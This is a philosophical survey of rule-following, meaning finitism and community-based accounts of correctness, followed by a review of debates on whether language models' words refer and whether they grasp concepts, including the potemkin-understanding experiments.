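A more radical view is meaning finitism, on which a word's past use never fixes its next application. Kusch (2004) defended it in *Meaning Finitism and Truth* and credited it to Barry Barnes and David Bloor, the founders of the Edinburgh School in the sociology of science. Speakers have a finite stock of earlier cases and must judge whether each new case is similar enough. Waismann thought a word's use leaves some possible cases undecided, but finitists think every new case is undecided until people decide it, and that people can later revise what they decided.

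In *Concept Application as Social Activity*, Barnes imagines a society much like ours that teaches "child" by pointing at children and "fetus" by pointing at animal embryos. Its members have never taken an interest in what grows in the human womb. When they do, some say it resembles the fetuses they have seen and can't also be a child, while others say it resembles children and can't also be a fetus. Each side can make the other's arguments by swapping the two words, and no scale exists for measuring which resemblance is greater.

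The thing in the womb will turn into a child, but that doesn't settle the matter, because a caterpillar is not a butterfly. According to Barnes, appealing to a hidden essence, such as a soul, doesn't settle it either. He regards talk of essences as a way of giving authority to one choice over another. The two sides of an abortion dispute might each choose the word that suits their interests, but he doesn't think this distorts anything, since there is no unbiased classification to depart from. He concludes that words we learn from examples have no extension fixed in advance, and that statements using them are not determinately true or false.

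Bloor's *Wittgenstein, Rules and Institutions* (1997) combined this sort of sociology with a collectivist reading of Wittgenstein, on which following a rule is a social institution. On this reading, one person's understanding can't establish what a rule requires, just as one person's decision can't turn a piece of paper into money.

The womb example is persuasive partly because it is unusual. It is much harder to believe that nothing yet determines whether "child" will be true of a four-year-old who walks into a playground tomorrow. A finitist can reply that every child differs from earlier ones in some way, and that people will agree about this one because perception and training incline them to. But those shared inclinations could settle many cases in advance. If "green" applies to whatever would look green to ordinary people in daylight, a stone at the bottom of the sea can be green before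 anyone has seen it. The community then helps fix the meaning of "green", but the stone's colour does not depend on anyone having judged it.

Tyfield (2008), in *The Impossibility of Finitism*, traces the problem to the assumption that a word's meaning develops as the set of things people have applied it to grows. If the meaning were only that set, it couldn't determine what to add next. A critic can therefore accept that past examples alone don't determine what the word applies to next, but deny that meaning consists only of those examples.

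### When everyone makes the same mistake

Blackburn noticed that finite dispositions are a problem for communities too. All the English speakers who ever live will do only finitely many sums, so their dispositions fit both addition and a function that differs from it for numbers beyond anyone's reach. The worry about Crusoe also applies to the whole community, since whatever seems right to it will be right. This is a serious problem for anyone who infers the strongest social view from the sceptical argument, because adding more people doesn't help if finite dispositions can't determine a meaning, and Jones's own may be enough if they can.

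Sometimes everyone seems to be wrong. For centuries English speakers commonly called whales "fish". In 1818 a New York jury decided that whale oil was fish oil under an inspection law, although a naturalist had testified that whales weren't fish. Perhaps people had been wrong about whales all along. Or perhaps "fish" just meant an animal that lives in the sea and has fins, in which case they had been right and zoologists changed the meaning of the word, much as astronomers seem to have done with "planet".

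Boghossian has a better example, because nobody can explain it as a change of meaning. On a dark enough night, some cows look like horses, and anyone would call them horses. If the community's dispositions determine correct use, "horse" is true of horses and also of some cows on dark nights. But we would say that everyone who called those cows horses was mistaken. Similar cases exist for almost any word, because the same bad lighting and disguises fool most of us.

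A constructivist has several possible replies:

- **People would correct themselves.** They would take back the word "horse" in the morning, so perhaps the correct use is the one that survives correction. This is close to how we ordinarily think about mistakes. But it favours some of the community's dispositions over others, and we need to know why daylight is better. If the reason is that people can tell horses from cows in daylight, the explanation assumes a standard of correctness that it was supposed to supply. And if there is some other way to pick out the good dispositions, we could apply it to one person's dispositions and leave the community out.
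- **A later community can say that an earlier one was wrong.** We can call a whale a mammal and say that our ancestors misclassified it, judging them by our own practice. This fits how people talk after a discovery. It doesn't explain how our ancestors could have been wrong if nobody had ever found out.
- **Agreement replaces truth.** A constructivist can admit that our ordinary idea of truth allows for everyone to be wrong, and say that the sceptical argument has shown this idea to be hopeless. Agreement is then the best substitute. Boghossian accepts that the ordinary idea of truth can't by itself refute this. His objection is that almost none of our words would then mean what we think they mean.

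The last reply is the most consistent, but it requires the sceptical argument to succeed against individuals and not against communities, which Blackburn's point makes hard to believe.

Constructivism about meaning must also apply to its own words. Most people think that a whole community can be wrong. If agreement determines how to use "wrong", they seem to be right, and the constructivist seems to be misusing the word. Finitists willingly apply their theory to itself, as Bloor had long insisted the sociology of knowledge should do. They can treat finitism as a proposal for how to extend the words "meaning" and "correct". But then they can't say that someone who rejects the proposal has overlooked a fact that holds independently of what people accept.

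The difficulty is worse for someone who concludes that there are no facts about meaning. If every statement of the form "this sentence means that" is false, then no sentence means anything. But a sentence has to mean something to be false, so those statements could not be false.

Kripke's Wittgenstein avoids this by denying that such statements even try to state facts. Boghossian thinks this fails too. Denying that a meaningful statement can be true requires treating truth as a real property that some meaningful statements can't have. But whether a sentence has that property depends on what it means, so if there are no facts about meaning, there are no facts about truth either. He calls this a sketch of an argument he gives in full elsewhere.

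George Wilson reads the sceptic as refuting only one idea of what facts about meaning are like, namely that speakers first single out a property and then make it the standard for using a word. Wilson suggests instead that what we mean "gets settled only over the course of time". This view keeps something of finitism without denying that people mean things, but critics argue that the sceptic can raise the same question about it.

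### Taking meaning as basic

Non-reductionists accept that Jones means addition but deny that anyone can explain this fact in terms that don't already involve meaning or understanding. Boghossian thought the greatest weakness in Kripke's argument was that Kripke gave no good reason to reject this view. We already knew that people can have general thoughts that apply to endless cases, and finding this mysterious doesn't show that it is impossible. Boghossian's own version takes the content of thoughts as basic and allows that the meanings of public words depend on what people intend and believe.

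John McDowell thinks the sceptic wrongly assumes that people have to interpret whatever is in their minds before they can act on it. If every rule needed another rule to interpret it, the regress would never end. But someone who has learned to follow signposts just turns left when the sign points left. Alexander Miller develops this into an answer to Kripke. He argues that it is a basic fact about Jones that she intends to use "+" for addition, and that her training lets her act on that intention without any further step.

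This gives the community a role but still allows it to be wrong. Other people trained Jones, and she might never have meant anything without them, but their agreement doesn't make 125 correct. Claudine Verheggen argues for a weaker social requirement. On her view, people can have the idea of being mistaken only if they have talked with someone else about a world they share, but they don't need to mean what the rest of a community means. Boghossian questions how non-reductionists could establish any such requirement. If McDowell won't say what correctness consists in, it is unclear how he can know that correctness requires a community.

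Non-reductionism fits what nearly everyone believes about 68 + 57, but it explains little. Boghossian later argued that, if meanings are fully determinate, they don't even supervene on the other facts. Two people could then be alike in every non-semantic respect, including their surroundings, while one meant plus and the other quus. That is hard to accept, and other non-reductionists don't think they have to. Another way to avoid it is to say that "plus" has no fully determinate meaning for numbers beyond anyone's reach. This wouldn't affect everyday arithmetic, but mathematicians prove theorems about all numbers, and they seem to know what they mean by "all".

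### Should Jones say 125?

Kripke objects that dispositions concern only what Jones would say. His objection depends on the claim that meaning is normative. Everyone in the debate can accept that if "green" means green, it applies correctly to green things and incorrectly to others. They disagree about whether this implies anything about what people ought to do.

Daniel Whiting thinks the meaning of "green" permits speakers to apply the word to green things and obliges them not to apply it to anything else. It would be absurd to say that they must apply it to every green thing, since there are far too many. Other considerations can outweigh both the permission and the obligation. For example, if a murderer asks where the green door is, you may have good reason to point to a red one.

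Anandi Hattiangadi, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss deny that meaning creates such obligations. Saying that "green" applies correctly to grass may just mean that it is true of grass. Someone who calls a red door green says something false. If that is wrong, it could be because lying is wrong or because she wanted to be helpful, so we don't need an additional duty that comes from the word's meaning. Whiting's obligations are hard to distinguish from these more familiar ones, since both usually require the same behaviour.

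If Hattiangadi, Glüer and Wikforss are right, dispositionalists don't have to explain how a disposition could determine what Jones should say. But they still have to find dispositions that give "+" the right extension, and the problems of finitude and error remain.

Hannah Ginsborg combines dispositions with a kind of normativity that doesn't depend on already knowing a rule. When Jones says 125, she takes this to be the appropriate way to continue, and she can do so without first grasping what "+" means. Unlike Brandom, Ginsborg thinks these norms are part of human nature and don't come from a community. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the answers Jones finds appropriate are still compatible with more than one interpretation of "+". Jones has no attitude, for example, to sums that are too long for her to read.

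## Do the words an AI system produces refer to anything?

If no fact makes Jones mean addition by "+", an AI system's words are no worse off than hers. The debate about AI starts from the assumption that people's words do refer to things, and asks whether the same words refer when a machine produces them. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the answers by which systems they credit with meaning, what kind of meaning, and on what grounds. Sixteen combinations are logically possible, but he finds that people have defended only five:

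1. Language models have syntax and nothing more. They track which forms of words follow which.
2. Their words also have inferential roles, connecting "car" with "vehicle" for example, but don't refer to anything.
3. Their words refer as well, because the models' internal representations share the structure of what the words stand for.
4. Their words refer because chains of communication connect them with things.
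5. Only chatbots' words refer, because developers have adjusted chatbots using human feedback.

Søgaard defends a sixth position, that the words of all these systems refer, because of both internal structure and outside causes. He thinks internal structure matters more for colour words, while chains of communication matter more for names.

Søgaard's evidence about internal structure comes largely from translation. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, which works like a position in a space. The positions of "dog", "cat" and other English words form a pattern much like that of their German counterparts, and researchers have used this to match words between languages without a dictionary. The similarity is only in the overall arrangement, since the representation of "dog" isn't like a dog in any way. Putnam's reshuffling argument is a reason for caution, because a structure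 can fit the world equally well under many assignments of reference. Søgaard replies to an older objection of this kind that the distances between words are fixed and many of the relations are recognisable ones, such as distance in time, so an arbitrary match won't fit. But a match with another representation isn't a match with dogs, and he calls it only "weak" reference.

Søgaard counts both producing meaningful words and understanding them as "having semantics", but the arguments below are only about the words.

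### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how a computer's symbols could mean anything apart from what people read into them. He called this the symbol grounding problem. One of his examples was someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every entry leads to more entries, as in the regress of definitions. Harnad thought some symbols had to be connected to things through perception.

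Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar idea to language models in 2020. They imagined a superintelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns English from messages sent by people on land. It learns to imitate how they use "coconut". But it has never been on land and can't connect the word with coconuts, so Bender and Koller concluded that it doesn't know what "coconut" means. They thought the same was true of a model trained only on text.

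The octopus example is better evidence about what the octopus knows than about what its messages refer to. Koch points out in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that the octopus fails because it can't distinguish the word's referent from other things, and that Kripke's examples of Feynman and Gödel suggest speakers can refer to something without being able to do this.

### Systems that process images and use tools

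Unlike the octopus, which has only text, many current AI systems also take images as input and send commands to tools. If someone photographs a coconut and asks such a system what it is, the word "coconut" in the answer depends on the coconut itself, through the light that reached the camera. A system that controls a robot arm can move the coconut and receive an image of the result.

But images don't settle what the words refer to. The qua problem remains, because the coconut in the photograph is also a fruit and a brown object. Most of the words in a system's answers will still come from text, as most people's knowledge of Peano does.

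A sceptic could also say that an image is just more symbols. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, note that the same kind of network can process text, brain scans or protein structures, and argue that the numbers it operates on don't encode which of these they came from. But the signals in a person's optic nerve don't encode their source either, so the lack of this information can't be enough to show that a system has no contact with what it photographs.

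### Words with a history

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen used the externalist tradition to argue in 2024 that even a model trained only on text may produce words that refer. Their critics' accounts suggest the following argument:

1. A speaker can refer to something without having experienced it, having true beliefs about it, or being able to recognise it.
2. What makes a word refer is its history, the causal links between a community's use of the word and the thing it stands for.
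3. The text used to train a model consists of words with such histories, and not of bare shapes.
4. The words in the model's output share those histories.
5. Therefore, they refer to the same things.

To support the first premise, Mandelkern and Linzen imagine that Luke has never heard of Peano until he reads a one-sentence article, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". He texts the sentence to a friend. Luke has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved it. If ants happened to leave a trail spelling out the same sentence, they wouldn't have said anything about anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen think a model's output is more like Luke's text than like the trail, because the model got the name from people who used it to refer to Peano.

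Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, consider a model trained only on ant trails that happen to spell English sentences. They think such a model would obviously have no philosophical significance, however fluent it was. Mandelkern and Linzen can agree, because on their view whether a model's words refer depends on the history of use behind the words in its training data, and the ant trails have no such history.

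The fourth premise needs more support. Søgaard objects that this kind of history is too easy to acquire, since even a model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would have it. Such a model might print "Peano" in a page of gibberish, and it is hard to believe that the word would refer to Peano. So it can't be enough that a word appeared in the training text and appears again in the output, and how it got from one to the other must also matter.

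### Why not oxygen?

In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag attacks the second premise. He assumes that explaining why one thing happened rather than another requires finding something that made the difference. Suppose John gets paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and José doesn't. If only John had untreated syphilis, that helps explain the difference, even though just one in ten people with untreated syphilis develops paresis. History can explain in the same way why "water" refers to H2O and not XYZ, because only H2O was around when people used the word. But it can't explain why "water" refers to H2O and not to oxygen, because wherever there was H2O there was also oxygen.

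Deferring to chemists doesn't obviously solve this. Whenever chemists are in contact with water, they are also in contact with oxygen. They may use "water" only for pure H2O in their scientific work, but a chemist who wants more warm water for a water bath will accept the ordinary mixture of heavier and lighter molecules, while one whose experiment is sensitive to their weight may not. Anyone who defers to chemists has to defer to the right uses of the word, and causal history alone doesn't determine which uses those are.

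Ostertag seems right that causal contact isn't enough to give a word its reference, but this problem applies to people's use of "water" as well as a machine's. Early speakers may have solved it by intending to name a liquid. That intention would then be part of the word's history, and a model's output could inherit the reference. Mandelkern and Linzen would have to accept that the relevant history includes what people intended, but they could keep their conclusion.

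They would still have to explain what it takes to inherit a word's reference. Kripke thought the speaker must intend to preserve it. Ostertag accepts that language models' words could refer if the models can have such intentions, or if reference doesn't require them, but he doubts that either is true.

### Do words refer, or do people?

Baggio and Murphy object that the argument covers only a narrow class of words. Names and words for natural kinds can be traced back to something, but it is unclear what the history of "democracy" or "mathematics" would lead to. "Here" and "now" depend on where and when the speaker is, and "us" often depends on whom the speaker means to include. For a system that controls a robot, "here" might refer to the robot's location, but it is harder to say where a chatbot is.

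They also point out that language models process tokens, which needn't be words. The software that prepares text for GPT-4 splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and "lessness" has little history of its own. This objection is less persuasive, because the reader of the output still sees "motionlessness", just as the reader of a printed page sees words even though the printer lays down dots of ink.

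Baggio and Murphy's deeper objection is that people, not words, refer to things, and that a word is more like an instruction to the mind. On this view, Luke's text and the ants' trail give the reader the same data, and the difference is that she assumes Luke meant something. If they are right, the training text contained no reference for a model to inherit. But accepting that objection means giving up the usual conclusion from Kripke's and Putnam's cases, that words in a public language refer to things, so people who find those cases convincing have little reason to accept it.

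Baggio and Murphy still want to check what chatbots say. If one prints "Peano taught in Bologna", we want to call that false, and not just on some reader's interpretation. They suggest that a chatbot's text can be *about* Peano or electrons without the system referring to them, because the text has the subject matter it would have if a person had written it. This preserves much of what Mandelkern and Linzen wanted, but it is unclear how the sentence can be false of Peano if nothing in it refers to him.

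### Can training replace an intention?

Koch argues that a model's words can fulfill the purpose of Kripke's requirement even if the model has no intentions or other mental states. The requirement was meant to exclude cases like the aardvark called Napoleon, so a speaker who borrows a name must do something to keep her use of it continuous with earlier use. People do this by forming an intention when they first learn the name. After that, they use it more or less automatically and keep referring to the same person unless they decide to use the name differently.

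Koch argues that training plays the role of the initial intention in a language model. Developers build the model to use words as people used them in the training text, so it won't arbitrarily start using "Napoleon" to refer to someone or something else. He extends the argument to words such as "gold", "money" and "woman", which people can introduce with examples and pass on much as they do names.

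In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green replies that models don't use words the way the people they got them from do. Someone who wrote that a beach ball was red may have been looking at it, and someone else may have been apologising. A model trained only on text can't look at the ball, and Koch doesn't claim that it can apologise. But Koch's argument requires only that the words keep their reference, not that models do everything people do with them. A person blind from birth can say that fire engines are red and refer to the same colour as everyone else.

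Green thinks there is an easier way to reach Koch's conclusion. He uses the philosopher J. L. Austin's term "phatic act", which means uttering words as words of a certain language, with a certain grammar. Green could utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that the first word is a noun and the second a verb. If the dog was barking, he would have said something true without knowing what he had said. Dust that settled in the shape of the same letters wouldn't contain words. Language models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that the words they produce have their usual meanings. Unlike Koch's argument, this one also covers words such as "every" and "not".

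Sensitivity to grammar doesn't seem to be enough, though. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If texts in the two languages had the same statistical patterns, training on either would produce the same model. So grammar can't explain why the output is in English rather than English*. The obvious explanation is that English speakers wrote the training text, so Green's argument also seems to depend on the history of the words.

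*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that training connects a model with that history. It compares training to counting how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy, which someone could do without caring what Kant was saying. The essay relies partly on ChatGPT's own description of how it works, which is weak evidence, though the description of training as learning patterns in sequences of tokens is standard. The comparison seems to understate what training takes in, which is the patterns around every word, including those that exist because people were writing about Peano.

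The essay concludes that ChatGPT's sentences are true or false anyway, because its designers built it to produce true and relevant sentences. A thermostat can similarly display the true sentence "The temperature is 70.3 F" without intending anything. This is a plausible reason for treating the output as statements. But the designers' aim can't connect the name "Peano" to Peano, since they may never have heard of him. They have to rely on the language that the rest of us already use to make that connection.

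### A bat in the window

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that none of this gives the output of a language model any meaning. They argue that:

1. A use of an expression has a meaning only if whoever produces it has certain intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models don't have these attitudes.
3. Therefore, their outputs are meaningless.

In their main example, Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window". She thinks the object she sees there is a flying mammal. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they take her to mean that a piece of sports equipment is stuck in the window. On that interpretation her statement would be true, but most people would judge it false. Her intention to talk about the animal seems to determine what "bat" means here, even though her listeners have good reason to interpret her differently.

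Intentions also settle many other aspects of meaning. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them. "Malik is quite tall" may be true of a boy of 130 cm when the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, but false when she is comparing him with people in general. "There is something in the boot" could be about footwear or, in British English, a car. This last example suggests a more general argument, that any string of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so a speaker has to adopt the conventions of one of them.

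These intentions don't have to be conscious. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and it is enough that her concept of the animal led her to say "bat".

### Does every use need an intention?

The examples show that a speaker's intention can determine which of a sentence's existing English meanings applies, but not that the sentence is meaningless without one. A grammar book might print "A bat is stuck in the window" to illustrate ambiguity. Its author intends neither meaning, but the sentence still has both. Green makes a similar suggestion about "Aristotle", which could refer to the philosopher or to the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. The surrounding text will often make one more likely, and where it doesn't, there may be no fact about which one a model's word refers to.

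*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* describes a case where a name is unambiguous even though nobody had its bearer in mind. A father and son, both called Samuel, share an e-mail account, and a bank's computer sends a message to "SAMUEL". The name refers to whichever of them the bank's records connect with the message. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that employees set up the system with a general intention to contact customers. But if such a general intention is enough for the name to refer, developers who want their chatbot to answer people in English have one too.

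The argument from possible languages is harder to answer, since whoever wrote the grammar book did intend to write English. But a chatbot that learned from English text and answers English speakers has a much closer connection with English than with any merely possible language. Mandelkern and Linzen think such a connection is enough, while Hattiangadi and Schoubye think an intention is also needed. The fact that many languages are possible doesn't settle which view is right.

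### Does a language model have anything like an intention?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend their second premise by describing how the models work. The word "bat" starts out as the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about. Training teaches the model to predict tokens, not to communicate. The model also selects each token partly at random from candidates that may not express the same thing, whereas Sita chooses between different ways of expressing one belief.

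The point about "bat" is true only of the first step. The network then repeatedly changes the numbers for each token in light of the tokens around it, so "bat" gets different numbers in a sentence about cricket than in one about caves. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own account, an implicit intention requires an internal representation that corresponds systematically to the right things and explains the speaker's words. It isn't obvious that no model could have one.

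They reply that a set of numbers can be interpreted in many ways. But so can activity in a brain, so this can't by itself show that the numbers represent nothing. The point about training isn't decisive either, because evolution favoured people who reproduced, and people still have intentions about bats. The second premise seems unproven rather than false. (How to tell whether a system has a concept of a bat is a question for later.)

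### Learning from meaningless text

People learn a great deal from chatbots, which would be surprising if the outputs meant nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this by saying that readers supply the meaning. If Sita found an ant trail that spelled out "A bat is stuck in the window", she would automatically read it as English. In effect, she would be pretending that an English speaker had written it, though she would admit if pressed that the trail itself meant nothing. They call meaning supplied in this way "ersatz meaning". When someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it prints that a bat can, nothing makes its word "bat" refer to the animal. Readers take it that way because the answer would otherwise be irrelevant and obviously false.

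This doesn't yet explain why the pretence works so much better for chatbots than for ants. Presumably it works better because a chatbot's output depends on the writing of people who knew about bats. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept that. Tree rings depend on past rainfall, and we can learn about rainfall from them without thinking that they refer to it. The usefulness of chatbots is therefore poor evidence that their words refer. A problem with this view is that a chatbot that prints the wrong dose of a medicine hasn't stated anything false, and there is no error until somebody reads it.

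Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald suggested in 2024 that a model's output might get its meaning from the training text, somewhat as a photocopy gets its meaning from the original. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, since it preserves what Carson wrote. They reject the comparison partly because a model trained on English* would turn out the same, which suggests that models aren't sensitive to meaning. But a photocopier isn't sensitive to meaning either, since it would copy a page of English* in the same way. A better reason to resist the comparison is that language models produce sentences nobody has written before, though people also do this with words they inherited from others.

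### Content without human-like intentions

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think theories of reference include features of human communication that reference doesn't require. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), they try to remove those features while keeping the theories' general pattern. Gareth Evans had proposed that a name refers to the dominant source of the information a speaker associates with it. Cappelen and Dever apply this to the information a system receives in training. If Peano is the dominant source of the information associated with "Peano", the system's word can refer to him without any intention on the system's part, however many writers the information passed through.

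Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, so either the name has no dominant source in the training text, or it refers to a famous boxer even when a chatbot is telling some other Muhammad his credit score. Cappelen and Dever could answer this by also counting the information in the conversation, which comes mostly from the customer and his bank. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's more serious objection is that not every effect represents its cause. Smoke, for example, is caused by fire but doesn't refer to it. So something more than causation has to make the model's internal states information about Peano, and not just effects of what people wrote about him.

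In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), Jumbly Grindrod avoids some of this difficulty by starting with theories of language rather than theories of thought. He argues that even if a model has no thoughts about Peano, its output may be meaningful because it depends on a language that already exists. One theory he uses is Ruth Millikan's, which explains a word's meaning by its function, roughly the effect that has led people to keep using it. On this theory, "Peano" had its function before anyone built a language model.

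### What each verdict assumes

Peano actually taught in Turin. The table shows what the different positions imply about a chatbot that prints "Peano taught in Bologna".

| Position | Verdict on the sentence | What it assumes about meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Mandelkern and Linzen | False | A word's history of use can be enough for it to refer |
| Koch | False | A borrower must continue earlier use, but needn't intend to |
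| Green | False | Words uttered as part of a language keep their conventional meanings |
| *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* | False | The purpose of an artefact can make its outputs true or false |
| Cappelen and Dever | False | A name can refer to the main source of the information a system has about it |
| Baggio and Murphy | About Peano, and open to checking | People refer, and words don't |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Meaningless until a reader interprets it | Each use needs its producer's intentions |

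On the definitional view, if definitions belong to the public language, the word "bachelor" can have a definition when a chatbot produces it, just as it does in a dictionary. If each speaker must have the definition in mind, whether the chatbot's word has one depends on what is inside the system.

The assumption that each use of a word needs its producer's own intention in order to refer is the hardest to accept, given the bank's e-mail and the sentence in the grammar book. It is more plausible for expressions like "here", "she" and "quite tall", whose meaning on a given occasion depends partly on what the speaker intends. If a chatbot has nothing that plays the role of an intention, and the context of the conversation doesn't settle how to interpret such an expression, its sentence may have no definite truth value even though every name in it refers.

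## What would show that an AI system has grasped a concept?

The word "bat" in a printed dictionary refers to bats, even though the dictionary has no concepts. A chatbot's words could also refer to things without the chatbot having any concepts, so evidence that it has one must come from what it can do with a word or what happens inside it when it uses the word. Theories of meaning disagree about what it takes to grasp a concept, and therefore about which evidence counts.

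On the definitional view, someone grasps "haiku" if she knows the conditions a poem must meet and can use them to sort poems. On an externalist view, her use of the word must track the right things, but she can be ignorant of a lot about them. In Burge's example, a patient has the concept of arthritis even though he thinks he has it in his thigh. On an inferential view, she must draw enough of the right inferences, such as that a haiku is a poem and that a poem with four lines isn't a haiku. An AI system can therefore fail by one of these standards and pass by another.

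### Inferential role learned from text

In 2022, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill made an early case for the inferential view of LLMs. They argued that a word can have meaning for a model through its conceptual role, the way the model's internal states relate to one another, and that many meaningful words have no identifiable referent. If they are right, the fact that a model only predicts text doesn't settle whether it has concepts, because we can't tell from the training task how its internal states are related.

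Søgaard finds it odd to deny that LLMs have at least this much. They are too small to memorise all their training text, so they have to predict it in some more compact way, and representing cars as vehicles helps them predict a story in which someone buys a car. He equates having inferential semantics with having a "world model", a broad network of concepts connected by recognisable relations. By that definition WordNet, a database of English words and the relations between them, can be a world model, even though it never infers anything. On this view, a system seems to need the right relations stored somewhere to grasp a concept, but it must also use them when a task calls for them.

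There is also a limit to what words alone reveal about what people mean by them. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, measure the uncertainty about a speaker's intended meaning M that remains once someone knows the utterance U. They divide it into two parts, where C is the context:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first part is ambiguity that remains even in context, and the second is what only the context can resolve. If the number of possible meanings is |M|, the probability p of recovering the right one from the utterance satisfies

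p ≤ 1 − (H(M | U) − H₂(p)) / log₂(|M| − 1)

where H₂(p) is the uncertainty about an event with probability p. Suppose a builder shouts "Slab!", which was Wittgenstein's example, and he is equally likely to mean any of four things: fetch one, remove one, count them, or watch out. The uncertainty is then 2 bits, and the formula is satisfied only if p is at most 0.25. More training text can't improve on this, and neither can a better network.

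The limit concerns what a speaker meant on one occasion. A person who reads "Slab!" on a scrap of paper faces it too, so it doesn't show that a model lacks the concept of a slab. A system is also less limited once it receives some of the context, such as the earlier conversation or an image of the building site.

### Defining a concept and then misapplying it

A teacher who hears a pupil define a haiku correctly will usually assume the pupil could recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked when that assumption is safe. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels each string 1 (a valid use of the concept) or 0 (not a valid use). One interpretation, f\*, is correct. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of orderly ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables,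 for example, will get all her haikus wrong in the same way. A few questions can therefore serve as a "keystone", a minimal set that a person can answer entirely correctly only if her interpretation is f\*. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers the keystone questions correctly but its interpretation isn't f\*. The name refers to the fake villages Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

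The experiment treated a correct definition as initial evidence that a model understood a concept, then tested whether the model could use the concept. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to classify examples of each concept, produce new examples under given constraints, and edit examples to make them fit or not fit. Counting only concepts that a model had defined correctly, the models misclassified about 27.5% of the examples, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They failed 40% of the tasks in both production and editing. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but failed to produce a rhyme when completing a poem in that scheme. When asked, it said that the words didn't rhyme.

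A model might do badly because it has a consistent but mistaken idea of slant rhyme, or because it has no settled idea at all. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, classify what it had produced. GPT-4o scored 0.64 on a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is no better than guessing. OpenAI's o3-mini, which works through a problem before answering, scored 0.03.

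In another test, models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them, and graded the answers. Claude wrote a question about how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered "third cousins", then marked that answer wrong. The disagreement rate was 0.62 on the same kind of scale, and o3-mini (0.66) did worse than GPT-4o (0.46) on this test. So a model that reliably recognises its own examples of a concept may still give grades that conflict with its own answers to questions about that concept.

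### What do the failures show?

The experiment had no human comparison group. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but they didn't measure how often people who can define "strict dominance" fail to construct a case of it. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions without being able to apply them. If so, being able to define a concept doesn't show that a person understands it either. The post's author still doubts that people would fail as often as the models did. The post also halves all the failure rates to undo a doubling in the paper, but the paper doubled only the classification rates in its main results, so the models did fail 40% of the production and editing tasks.

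The paper partly anticipates the objection about memorised definitions with a further analysis, which counted a model's other answers only if the model had given the right definition and classified several examples correctly. The answers that counted were only modestly better, so a longer exam of the same kind would not have removed the problem for these models.

Another difficulty is that f\* is less clearly defined for some concepts than for others. Game theorists have stipulated what strict dominance is, but experts had to judge whether posts on a Reddit forum about overreacting showed particular psychological biases. Borderline posts may have no right answer. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, found a similar problem in tests of whether a system can tell that two expressions, such as "Robert" and "he", refer to the same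 person. The tests use competing definitions of coreference and rank models differently. But disagreement over definitions doesn't fully explain models' errors, because Porada also found that models often failed after slight changes to a test's conditions, in ways one wouldn't expect of a person.

For an externalist, someone can misapply a concept and still have it, as Burge's patient does. Potemkins are therefore much better evidence that a model hasn't mastered a concept than that it lacks the concept. They are strongest as evidence against the usual practice of inferring mastery from exam scores, the paper's main target.

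*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) questions the word "illusion". In people, the abilities to carry out a task, explain it, predict its results and spot mistakes in it tend to go together, though imperfectly. In an LLM they may coexist without being integrated, and a model may have some without the others. The paper points out that a failed poem doesn't reveal whether the model lacks the machinery for rhyming, didn't use it, used it wrongly, or used it correctly before something else overrode the result. This seems right, so looking inside the model could settle which of these happened, which more questions about poems can't do.

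The models in the potemkin experiment had all appeared by early 2025. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations of AI, warns against assuming that such results describe current systems. By May 2026 leading models such as GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 could reason at length and use tools, and a test without these features may understate what they can do. The audit adds that older results may still hold, since a new model may fail in the same way. The potemkin rates show that a fluent system can be much better at defining concepts than at applying them, but they don't show how large this gap is in the systems people use now.

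### Testing for a rule

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, start from Kripke's sceptical argument that a person's past sums fit "quus", a rule that differs from addition only for sums the person hasn't yet done, as well as they fit addition. A model's training text is also a finite record of use, so high scores on new examples that resemble the old ones don't show which rule the model has acquired, if any. They propose testing two capacities that they think let people go beyond the examples they have seen: abstraction, which replaces particular values with variables, and recursion, which applies a procedure repeatedly to its own output.
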